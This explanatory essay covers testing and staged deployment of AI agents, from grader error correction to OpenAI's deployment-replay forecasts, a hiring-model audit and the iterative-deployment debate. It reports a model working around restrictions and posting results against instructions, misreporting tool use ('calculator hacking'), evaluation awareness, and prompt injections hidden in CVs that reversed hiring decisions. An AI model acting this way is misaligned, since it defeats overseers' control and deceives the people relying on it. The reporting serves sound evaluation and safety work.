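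Here that gives (0.0288 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, which is right. The formula dates from 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to language-model graders. The paper estimates the two rates from a *calibration set*, replies that both people and the grader have marked. In one of its examples, a grader accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. A model that is right 50% of the time then appears to be right 60% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time appears to be right 84% of the time, so the gap between them appears to be 24 percentage points instead of 40.

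The correction needs a good calibration set. If the retailer estimated the false-alarm rate at 3% instead of 2%, the corrected error rate would fall below zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of models that recommend products and films, had this problem. Its calibration set for one film catalogue contained only three recommendations from outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. In Lee and colleagues' example, about 200 marked answers narrow the uncertainty to 10 percentage points. That may be precise enough to compare two mediocre models, but it is far too wide to measure an error rate of 1%.

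Mistakes can also cancel out and make a grader look better than it is. In the study of recommenders, the grader made 24 mistakes, but its 8 false alarms and 16 misses partly offset each other in the overall rate. A grader may also make different mistakes on different models. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), this can make a comparison between models unreliable when they share a calibration set. The retailer should therefore have clerks mark replies from both the old and the new version of its agent.

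When errors are rare, it is often simpler to use the grader to choose which replies people read. Clerks could read all 288 flagged replies in about 14 hours and find the 90 bad ones. They could then read 1,000 of the 9,712 replies that the grader passed. If they found no errors, the rule of 3/*n* would put the upper limit on missed errors at about 29.

A clean result is also weaker evidence if the grader misses errors. If the grader catches only half of serious errors and flags none in 600 cases, the upper limit on the serious error rate is 1% instead of 0.5%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, likewise advises checking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before trusting a report that it found none.

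### Writing down the threshold first

Before anyone sees the scores, the retailer should write down the result it needs. Otherwise, a manager who has promised the board a launch date and then sees four errors can easily persuade herself that four is acceptable.

The costs of failure can help her choose. The agent saves about £80,000 a month, and each wrongful refund costs £30. The retailer might decide it can afford to lose £12,000 a month to wrongful refunds, which is 400 refunds, or 1% of conversations. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, it can allow no more than one wrongful refund in 600 test cases.

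That rule can reject an acceptable system. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, would fail about 80% of the time by making two or more errors in 600 cases. With 3,000 cases, the retailer could allow up to 20 errors, and the same agent would fail only about 8% of the time. A larger test therefore helps managers who want to launch as well as cautious reviewers.

The rule should also specify what happens after a failure. If staff may rewrite the instructions and rerun the same 600 cases until the agent passes, they will fit the instructions to those cases. The retailer needs new conversations for the final test.

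### OpenAI's replay of real conversations

Developers also have difficulty finding realistic tests. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* described a method that uses past conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. Researchers cut off a real conversation after a randomly chosen user message and have the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader checks the reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast, which researchers can compare with the rate in real use after release.

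In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who allowed OpenAI to use their data, and software removed identifying details first. The sample left out ChatGPT Enterprise conversations, conversations with attached files, and use by firms that connect their own software to OpenAI's models. The results therefore apply better to ordinary ChatGPT use than to a retailer's agent.

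The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. They first tested whether the replay could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common. OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had previously caused trouble, covers only nine of the behaviours, all of them kinds of banned content. When the rate of one of those nine changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Across all tracked behaviours with changes that large, the replay was right 84% of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% prominently, but with only 13 cases, one more mistake would have lowered it to 85%. When the researchers also included small changes in the nine kinds of banned content,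 the replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

Forecasting the actual rates was harder. OpenAI says its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, the replay did no better overall than simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model (p = 0.66, so the data gave no support for an improvement). Individual forecasts varied widely, as these rates per 100,000 replies show:

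| Behaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

*Calculator hacking* means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The replay predicted that it would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common.

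Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between the two models, so a forecast of "no change" is hard to beat. Where the rate did change by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay came closer to the actual rate than that forecast for 8 of 11 behaviours. But nobody knows before release which rates will change, so a firm can't trust the replay only for those. The replay is most useful as a warning that something may have changed, which staff should then investigate by other means.

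The largest errors seem fixable. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's conversations using the same model, the rates still differed from those in real use, so the replay software caused part of the error. They estimate that with perfect replay software, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

The researchers published their predictions before the release of GPT-5.4 and revised them afterwards, but before anyone on the team had seen the results. After seeing the results, they found two mistakes in the figures they were comparing against, both of which had made the replay look better than it was. One was a copying error that gave the previous model's rate of invented facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Because the original plan was public, readers can see what changed and why.

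Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of the replayed conversations would also have revealed it before release, when nobody was looking for it. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common and already known to the researchers when they ran the search. OpenAI says the method can't measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

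### When a model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every evaluation and still cause trouble after release.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from real use or from a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests. Across six groups of conventional tests, it classified between 98.9% and 100% as tests. The model relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

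A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it while working, so the researchers also searched the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for thoughts about how people were checking or scoring its work. They found such thoughts in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of replayed ones, but in 62% of tests for scheming and 76% of tests for cheating on tasks. An automatic monitor judged that these thoughts often influenced what the model did in those tests, though the monitor was itself a language model. These methods would miss cases where the model recognised a test without writing that down.

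The retailer can easily remove the most obvious clues from its tests. If the customer is called "Test User 1" and order number 00001 always contains a broken kettle, the agent may well recognise that it is being tested. Copies of real orders with invented names and addresses would be harder to recognise as tests.

### Replaying a firm's own logs

The retailer can copy OpenAI's method on a small scale if its privacy notice and the law let it use customers' messages this way. It should replace names and addresses with invented ones, pick random points in recent conversations, and have the new version of the agent write the next reply. Staff then score the replies by the rules they have already set.

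The retailer should also replay the same conversations with the current model. It already knows roughly how often that model makes mistakes, so if the replay gives a very different rate, something in the replay is unrealistic. For example, the order system might be returning today's stock levels for a conversation from March. The retailer should fix the problem before relying on any result for the new model.

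An agent that can pay refunds must not pay real ones during a replay. OpenAI faced the same problem when it replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff, so it used another language model to imitate the tools. Without extra information, the imitation was easy to detect. A model asked to pick the real session out of a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the researchers gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only access to network services. The retailer's task is simpler because it can connect the agent to a copy of the order database and a payment function that only records attempted payments.

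If the retailer replayed a full month of logs, all 40,000 conversations, and found no serious errors, the upper limit on serious errors would still be three a month. The result also holds only if customers keep writing the same kinds of message. If the retailer lets the agent do something new, such as change delivery addresses, the old conversations won't contain the requests that people will make once they hear about it.

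A firm launching its first agent has no agent logs to replay. It could instead use old emails to its call centre, which at least contain its own customers' complaints. Williams and colleagues had some success even with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data.

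### An audit of AI in hiring

The retailer also uses a model to rank job applicants, and it can't easily test the model against past decisions because those may have been unfair. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) avoid this problem by creating CVs whose correct order they know in advance. They took 14 job descriptions from five sectors in India and had a language model write a CV that met each job's requirements. They then made 14 altered versions of each CV by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones. Four open models judged the resulting 210 CVs, 20 times each. Fifteen experts compared pairs of CVs and agreed with the intended order in about 80% of their judgements, so the intended order is an imperfect standard.

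The results depended heavily on whether the model was asked for a score or a yes-or-no decision. When the researchers removed three required qualifications from a CV, the average score out of 100 fell for at least 13 of the 14 jobs with every model. When they asked only whether to shortlist the applicant, the shortlisting rate fell for just 2 jobs with one model and for 12 with another. MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score for a software engineer from 72.0 to 59.5, but it still shortlisted the weaker CV every time. A firm that tested only the model's scores and then used it for yes-or-no decisions would have missed this problem.

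In side-by-side comparisons of two CVs, all four models chose the stronger CV more often when it came second. Two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. If the retailer wants to use such comparisons, it should run each pair in both orders and send it to a recruiter when the answers conflict.

Roy and colleagues also changed the names on the CVs. They found no statistically significant overall difference in scores between Indian surnames linked to disadvantaged castes and other surnames, although individual scores sometimes differed sharply. They report little or no bias in any of the models, but this understates the evidence of bias in Nemotron-3-Ultra. In a further test with names linked to US racial and ethnic groups, that model's scores differed significantly in 29 comparisons between groups.

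The audit then tested who could change a decision. When the models had only the hiring rule, they obeyed 65% of requests from unauthorised staff to waive a requirement and shortlist a candidate. Telling the models what each user was allowed to do reduced this to 6%, and marking the user's text so that the models could distinguish it from the firm's instructions reduced it further. The audit also checked whether the controls blocked legitimate exceptions, and under the strictest arrangement, three of the four models obeyed every authorised request.

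Applicants can hide instructions in a CV, such as a claim that the manager has already chosen them. Without protection, three of the four models often followed these instructions. Marking the whole CV as untrusted text made this much less frequent for two models, and a simple warning was enough for GPT-OSS, but Nemotron still followed the instructions when the CV was marked. So the retailer can't assume that a defence that works on one model will work on the model it uses. It should also enforce permissions in the software around the model, so that a model that follows hidden instructions can't make an unauthorised change.

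Reading the model's explanation would not reliably expose such an attack. In all 93 cases where an attack reversed a decision, the explanation also contained a new fault, such as a claim, unsupported by the CV, that the applicant met a requirement. A recruiter might find the explanation convincing unless she checked it against the CV.

The audit is a good template for testing one particular system, because it covers the instructions, the form of the answer and the permissions as well as the model. GPT-OSS followed no unauthorised requests under the strictest arrangement, but these tests used only 56 CVs. The true rate of following such requests could be as high as about 5% even if the CVs were independent, and they weren't, because each job supplied four of them. The attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas a real applicant could try again with different wording.

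Roy and colleagues did not test whether high scorers would be good at the job. The retailer could compare its hires' scores with their performance a year later, but it would learn nothing about the applicants it turned down. To learn about them, it would have to interview some applicants the model ranked low.

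## The argument for deploying while understanding is incomplete

Even careful tests leave a firm with questions that only real use can answer. The firm can start using the system on a small scale and learn as it goes, or it can wait until it knows more. The argument for starting small has five steps:

1. Some failures appear only when people use a system.
2. Waiting has costs, both for the firm and for the people the system would help.
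3. Failures in early, limited use are small, and the firm can correct them.
4. What the firm learns will still apply when it widens the system's use or adopts the next system.
5. So limited deployment is safer than waiting, or at least better.

The conclusion makes two claims, that early deployment is safer and that it is better. Because a system that nobody uses harms nobody, early deployment is safer only if the small failures it reveals prevent larger ones later. It can be better without being safer if its benefits outweigh the harm. The retailer might reasonably accept a few wrongful refunds in return for an agent that handles 2,000 conversations a month, but it would be giving up some safety to save money.

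### OpenAI's statement of the argument

Developers call this approach *iterative deployment*. They release systems one after another, or to widening groups, to learn from real use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement from early 2025, bases the approach on a view of how AI progresses.

OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every mental task at least as well as a person, to arrive in a single leap. A developer who expects a leap can only practise for it, and should treat weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI says it did this in 2019, when it at first withheld its language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. In that case, a developer can learn from the current system how to make the next one safe, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

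OpenAI qualified this claim, calling lessons from earlier models and different training methods useful but "not definitive" for later ones. Its argument also doesn't justify releasing every model, because it accepted that some future models might carry unacceptable risks. OpenAI said it might restrict such a model to trusted users, or release only the tools and technologies that the model had helped to develop.

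### Collingridge's dilemma of control

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described a similar problem with technology in general. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to decide what to change. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

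*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers could have changed its design without much trouble, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Once the damage was obvious, too much else depended on the car to change it easily. The same could happen to the retailer in a year. On the agent's first day, the clerks can easily take over again, but nobody knows the agent's faults. A year later the staff know most of the faults, but most of the clerks have left and the warehouse plans its restocking from the refund log.

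Collingridge advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, so that they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo its effects at little expense. He didn't expect better forecasts to solve the problem. His advice favours a small trial of the refund agent over a full launch. But Genus and Stirling report that he also wanted people to avoid decisions they can't take in small steps. That would rule out some releases altogether. If a developer publishes a model's *weights*, the learned numbers needed to run it, people can copy them and the developer can't get them back.

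Croy objects that keeping a system easy to correct costs money, and that a firm can't decide how much to spend without some idea of how bad its mistakes will be. Suppose the retailer could pay £300,000 a year to keep enough clerks in reserve to replace the agent. If it would lose £1 million by being unable to stop a faulty agent, the reserve pays for itself only when the chance of such a fault is above 30% a year. Collingridge denied that anyone could make useful estimates of this kind early on. Croy answers that people usually know something, even if they don't know enough. The retailer, for example, has years of records about refunds to draw on for the refund agent. For a new kind of model, the estimate may be little more than a guess.

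Later experience suggests that the dilemma is real but not hopeless. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that societies have managed new technologies fairly well when the harm came through a familiar mechanism, such as a known pollutant, or when engineers and operators built precautions into equipment and routines, as in civil aviation. Societies have had more trouble with newly discovered mechanisms and with broad, loosely defined capabilities. A general-purpose language model looks like one of the hard cases. The refund agent is easier because its most common failure, paying the wrong people, is a familiar kind of harm.

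### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how internal use of a model revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI built the model to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and OpenAI had opened it to limited, monitored internal use.

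Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. The new model often kept trying and sometimes worked around the restriction. Checks on individual actions weren't enough to catch this, because each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it and alert the user, and made the model's actions easier for users to inspect.

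OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later said it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since.

### What the case proves

The case is good evidence that a developer's tests can miss important behaviour. OpenAI had something to gain from the story, because a model that gets around restrictions sounds powerful. But the company also had to admit that its own controls had failed, which few firms do for publicity. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, it kept the post off its official account because it worried that people would see it as hype.

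It is less clear whether only deployment could have revealed these failures. One of OpenAI's examples happened during an internal evaluation. The company was able to write tests for the behaviour after the incidents, so longer and more realistic tests might have found some of it earlier. OpenAI's experience shows that its existing tests were inadequate, but does not show that no test would have worked.

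There is even less evidence that the repairs worked. OpenAI published no count of sessions, unwanted actions or misses, so outsiders can't estimate how often the model still misbehaves. The replay used situations in which the model had already misbehaved, and OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to those failures, so improvement was to be expected. OpenAI also decided which misses were minor. Press coverage such as NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* relies on the company's post, so it isn't independent confirmation.

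Firms can also learn little from this case about public releases, because the users were OpenAI's own staff and the company could end the trial by cutting off their access.

### What waiting costs

For the retailer, waiting mostly means lost savings. OpenAI argues that waiting also has a downside for society. People can adapt to AI as it improves if they meet each new system in turn. If a developer kept three models to itself and then released a fourth, its customers would have to deal with all the changes at once.

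Releasing a model can also leave everyone with less time to understand the next one. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi argues that ChatGPT's main effect was to set off a rush of spending and interest in AI. Other developers can also learn from a public model or copy it. He still thinks releasing models is helpful for now, with proper precautions, although he suspects OpenAI does it mainly for business reasons. He says iterative deployment is good only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop.

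Waiting has little value if nobody learns anything in the meantime. If the retailer shelves its agent for six months and runs no tests, it will know no more about the agent than it does today. A fair comparison is therefore between a trial and further testing, and the retailer may be able to do both.

### Whether early failures stay small

Critics of OpenAI's 2025 statement doubted that a gradual release would protect the public. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the risks of AI, said gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully dealt with them (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and said no other industry could get away with it.

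A defender of iterative deployment can reply that no firm ever removes every danger, so somebody will always be the first to meet the ones that remain. It's better if those people are few and the firm is monitoring the system. Drug companies also expose patients to undiscovered side effects, but they do it with volunteers who have agreed to the risk, under rules that outsiders enforce. A customer who writes about a broken kettle hasn't agreed to any risk. The retailer could reduce this difference by telling customers that they are writing to an AI agent, offering them a clerk instead, and repaying anyone who loses money through the agent's mistakes.

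Chaudhry's objection is much stronger where money can't repair the harm. A trial limits how many people a failure can reach, but not how badly it hurts each of them. If the agent gives a woman's new address to a violent former partner, she is in the same danger whether the agent was handling 5% of conversations or all of them.

Some effects also outlast the trial. OpenAI's long-running model posted a research result publicly, although staff had told it to share results only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already used the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. This did no obvious harm, but OpenAI would have had the same difficulty withdrawing a customer's data if the model had posted that.

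Agents can also do harm before anyone has time to react, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by NDTV Profit. With cars, regulators had decades to react, and they let millions of polluting vehicles onto the road before cleaning them up. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts this as a success only if the environment doesn't collapse suddenly or irreversibly first.

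### Whether the lessons carry over

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time. He wasn't convinced that OpenAI's systems would differ so little between releases. The long-running model's behavior supports his doubt, because it often kept trying when it met a restriction, while experience with earlier models suggested it would give up.

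OpenAI could answer that waiting makes the next step larger, and that it can release an unfamiliar model to a few people first, as it did in this case. A limited release is probably the best way to handle a large step. But a developer can't fully control how much a model's behaviour changes between versions. thezvi counts GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model, among the releases that felt like sudden changes. He expects that at some future step, safety methods will stop working just as failures become more dangerous.

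Later events partly test whether OpenAI's July lessons carried over. After the August escape that led OpenAI to pause training, the company tightened network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September, had also become more persistent.

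OpenAI found the problem before releasing the model to the public, so it seems to have learned what to look for, but apparently not how to stop new models from behaving this way. It isn't clear whether these systems ran under the July safeguards, so the later incidents don't prove that the safeguards failed.

thezvi thinks OpenAI treated the symptoms in July. He praises the company for pausing the model and publishing a candid account. But he doubts that forgetfulness was the main cause, since the model had openly said that it was getting around a restriction. He had hoped to read that the model now rarely tried to do such things. Instead, OpenAI reported that its safeguards caught more of the attempts. He warns that a developer who keeps patching individual problems without finding their cause is "sitting on a time bomb".

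The best reply is that a patch reduces harm while researchers look for the cause, just as doctors bring down a dangerous fever before they know which infection caused it. OpenAI also says its models behaved more safely in use when they improved on tests it built from real incidents. If so, its changes affected the models' behaviour as well as the monitoring.

The reply is weaker if a more capable model can get past several safeguards in the same way. Suppose a firm has four safeguards, and each misses 10% of unwanted actions. If the misses are independent, one unwanted action in 10,000 gets past all four, but if the same skill defeats every safeguard, so that they all miss the same actions, one in ten does. thezvi expects something closer to the second case as models improve.

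The retailer can make a similar mistake with strangers who pose as account holders. Its staff could add an instruction against each new story a thief uses, but the list would grow every month. Checking customers' identities in the order software, before the agent can open an account, would remove the weakness all these stories rely on.

Deployment can also teach the next model something that nobody intended. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) considers what happens when developers train new models on the outputs that users chose to keep from older ones. Those choices act as a hidden reward, which may conflict with the model's safety training. Suppose the retailer trains its next agent on the replies that customers rated highly. Customers like refunds, so the agent may learn to grant too many. This harm is possible but unmeasured, and it is a good reason to check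 the training data.

### Who has to prove what

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, was closely involved in the release of GPT-2 and objected to how the company described the model. According to Nolan, Brundage's view is that OpenAI released it in steps and shared what it learned at each one, as the company's current philosophy recommends. Brundage said that none of this caution depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

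Brundage feared that by treating the caution over GPT-2 as a mistake, OpenAI was shifting the burden of proof onto people who worried about a model. Under this standard, he thought, the company would keep releasing models unless those people had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

OpenAI's statement says that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and it commits the company to testing before release, so it doesn't set such a rule. A defender could add that the opposite rule can't be satisfied, because no test can prove that a system will never fail badly. Both points are fair, but Brundage was worried about how the company would behave under pressure. People who remember GPT-2 as a false alarm may be slower to raise the next alarm. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but that doesn't show the caution was a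 mistake, since nobody knew that at the time.

Developers increasingly accept that they have to justify releasing a system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a growing focus on showing that a system is safe enough to deploy. One way to show this is with a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. Safety cases come from industries such as aerospace, nuclear power and car manufacturing, as Feakins (2026) notes in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

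Even so, a developer can change its own safety requirements. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to developers' safety frameworks, describes one framework that used to forbid the external release of a model if tests indicated a high risk of catastrophe. The later version allows deployment if the developer has validated that its mitigations reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The developer disclosed this change openly. It still has to produce evidence, but a high-risk test result no longer rules out release.

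### Looking inside the model

A firm can also learn about a model without deploying it, by studying its internal calculations. Researchers call this work *interpretability*. In April 2025 Amodei argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the research needed to move much faster.

Amodei's case starts from a weakness in behavioural evidence. If researchers worry that a model might deceive them, they can't rely on what it does in front of them, just as police can't find terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. A trial deployment has the same weakness, because a model that behaves well until it has more power or less supervision will produce a good record and false confidence.

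Amodei thought the research was promising but far from complete. Anthropic had identified over 30 million *features*, combinations of a model's internal units that correspond to recognisable concepts, in one medium-sized model, but he believed even a small model might contain a billion concepts. In one experiment, a team deliberately gave a model a flaw for other teams to find. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, though the teams knew there was a flaw to find.

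Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027. Amodei was more confident that it would reach that point within five to ten years, but he feared that extremely powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He therefore wanted companies to assign more people to interpretability and disclose how they used it. He also supported limits on chip exports to China, partly because a lead of a year or two would give democratic countries time to spend on interpretability before building more powerful systems.

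Amodei argues that developers can't learn everything they need to know about a model from its use alone, so they should fund other ways of understanding it. He isn't arguing against all deployment, and Anthropic has continued to sell its models. A deployer can ask the developer whether anyone examined the model's internals before release, and what they found.

### A trial in numbers

The case for a trial depends heavily on the trial's details, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a firm thinks a system has an 80% chance of being good and a 20% chance of being bad. Full use brings a gain of 100 if the system is good and a loss of 600 if it is bad. Releasing it to everyone is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 600 = −40 on average, compared with 0 for not deploying it.

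Now suppose the firm first gives the system to 5% of its users. If the system is good, the firm widens its use and still gains 100. If it is bad and the trial reveals this, the firm withdraws it after losing 30, which is 5% of the full loss. If it is bad and the trial does not reveal this, the firm loses the full 600.

| Choice | Result if the system is good | Average result if it is bad | Expected value |
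| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Don't deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release to everyone | 100 | −600 | −40 |
| 5% trial that always reveals a bad system | 100 | −30 | 74 |
| 5% trial that reveals a bad system half the time | 100 | −315 | 17 |
| 5% trial in which a bad system does all its damage | 100 | −600 | −40 |

A trial that catches every bad system is much better than not deploying, while one that misses half of them is only slightly better. If the whole loss can occur during the trial, starting small doesn't protect the firm, and it would do better not to deploy.

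The numbers also help with Brundage's question about the burden of proof. Releasing this system to everyone is a mistake even though it is probably good. Full release is worthwhile only if the chance that the system is bad is below about 14%. If the possible loss were 6,000, the chance would have to be below about 1.6%. The evidence a firm needs before release should therefore depend on how much damage the system could do, and critics don't have to prove that it is dangerous.

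A firm usually has options besides running a trial or not deploying. Suppose it could spend some months on further tests that would catch half of all bad systems, but the delay would reduce the gain from a good system to 90. Testing and then releasing to everyone would be worth 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 600 = 12, slightly less than the 17 from the imperfect trial. Running the tests and then the trial would be worth 40.5, if the trial catches half of the bad systems that the tests missed. So the firm shouldn't skip the tests, even if some failures appear only in use.

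### When the argument holds

The value of a trial depends on three quantities. Let *s* be the share of the total loss that occurs before the firm can withdraw a bad system, *d* the chance that the trial reveals it, and *w* the chance that the firm then withdraws it in time. The average gain is 0.8 × 100 = 80 and the average loss from full release is 0.2 × 600 = 120, so

value of the trial = 80 − 120 × [1 − *d* × *w* × (1 − *s*)]

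The trial is better than not deploying only if *d* × *w* × (1 − *s*) exceeds one-third. The argument for starting small therefore depends on bounded harm, a good chance of detection and the power to withdraw. It also depends on the trial being a reliable guide to wider use, which the formula assumes.

The harm from a trial has to be small in absolute terms, not just as a share of the harm from full deployment. If a bad system could cause a loss of 8,000 instead of 600, a 5% trial could cost 400. Even with perfect detection, the trial would then be worth only 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 0. The loss also may not shrink with the number of users. Losses from wrongful refunds roughly do, but an agent with access to the whole customer database could leak all of it in its first conversation. The retailer can limit the harm by capping refunds and hiding addresses before the trial begins.

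If a firm runs a 5% trial and is certain to withdraw the agent when it detects a fault, the chance of detection has to be above about 35%. In one month, a 5% trial of the refund agent covers 2,000 conversations. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations has an 86% chance of appearing in that trial, but one that occurs once in 20,000 has only about a 10% chance. Even if a fault appears, somebody has to notice it, and customers don't report every wrongly refused refund.

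A firm that detects a problem may still be unable to act on it. Suppose the trial reveals half of all bad systems, and the firm can withdraw only half of those. The value of the trial then falls from 17 to −11.5. The retailer could be in this position if it dismissed its clerks as soon as the trial began, or if the board had already announced the savings. A developer that publishes a model's weights has almost no power to withdraw the model, however closely it monitors what people do with the weights.

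The lessons of a trial have to apply to people who weren't in it. If the retailer tries the agent only on its own staff, it will learn little about how the agent handles thieves or customers who write in a second language. It may then expand the agent's use based on a result that doesn't apply to those groups.

The lessons also have to apply to the next system if the firm plans to rely on them. Suppose the firm believes that a successful trial has taught it enough to raise the next system's chance of being good from 80% to 90%. Full release would then be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30, so the firm might be tempted to skip the trial. Even if the firm is right, another perfect trial would be worth 87. If it is wrong and the chance is still 80%, full release loses 40 on average.

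## Widening use in stages

A trial protects a firm only if any harm stays small, the firm finds any faults, and it can withdraw the system. A staged release is a series of such trials. In the first stage, the system can't affect anyone. Before the firm widens the system's use or permissions at each later stage, the system must pass a *gate*, a condition written down in advance.

### From old cases to live customers

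The retailer could release a new version of its refund agent in five stages.

| Stage | What the agent does | What the retailer can learn | Who could suffer from an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replay | Answers old conversations | Whether common errors have changed | Nobody |
| Shadow mode | Answers today's messages, but only testers see the replies | How it handles current complaints | Nobody |
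| Drafts | Proposes replies and refunds for a clerk to approve | Which proposals clerks change, and why | Customers whose clerk misses the error |
| Small live share | Handles 5% of conversations alone | How customers react to it | Some of 2,000 customers a month |
| Wider use | Handles more conversations, then gains permissions one at a time | Rarer faults | Up to 40,000 customers a month |

*Shadow mode* means running a system beside staff without letting it affect anything. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends it for high-risk uses in clinical and research software, because staff can check the outputs without endangering a patient. At the retailer, shadow mode would also test the agent on complaints too recent to be in the old logs, such as those about a product launched last week. But it can test only one reply at a time. If the agent would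 have asked for a photo of the broken kettle but the clerk offers a refund at once, the customer responds to the clerk, and the retailer can't see how the customer would have answered the agent.

Some systems can skip a stage. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests that a small share of live traffic may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises. An agent that can modify records may need shadow mode or human approval instead. The refund agent needs both, because it pays out money.

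The system also has to stay the same throughout a stage. If staff rewrite the agent's instructions in the third week, the retailer should start counting again.

### How T-Tech automated customer support

In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026), Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues describe how their company, T-Tech, went through similar stages with a system that operates its customer-support software. Support staff answer customers in a chat window and carry out procedures such as credit requests and account checks.

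T-Tech first recorded how staff handled their sessions, typically for at least a week, and trained a model to predict their next action. The model then began to propose actions. It could take harmless steps alone, such as opening a screen, but staff had to approve critical ones, such as sending a message or closing a chat. They accepted 92% of its proposals to transfer a chat and 87% of its proposed clicks, but only 51% of its messages. T-Tech could see from this that the model was much closer to being ready to handle procedures than to write to customers.

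The company also analysed 9,370 proposals that staff had rejected over four days and estimated that 37% of the rejections came from personal preferences or optional steps. If the retailer counted every draft its clerks changed as an error, it might hold back an agent whose replies were merely not to the clerks' taste.

In the third stage, T-Tech used the staff's decisions to train a second model, the *critic*, to estimate whether a critical action was correct. The system carried out an action only if the critic's score was above a threshold, and otherwise handed control to a person. T-Tech chose the threshold so that staff would have accepted a target share of the actions, for example 90%. A person still reviewed the final step of every session.

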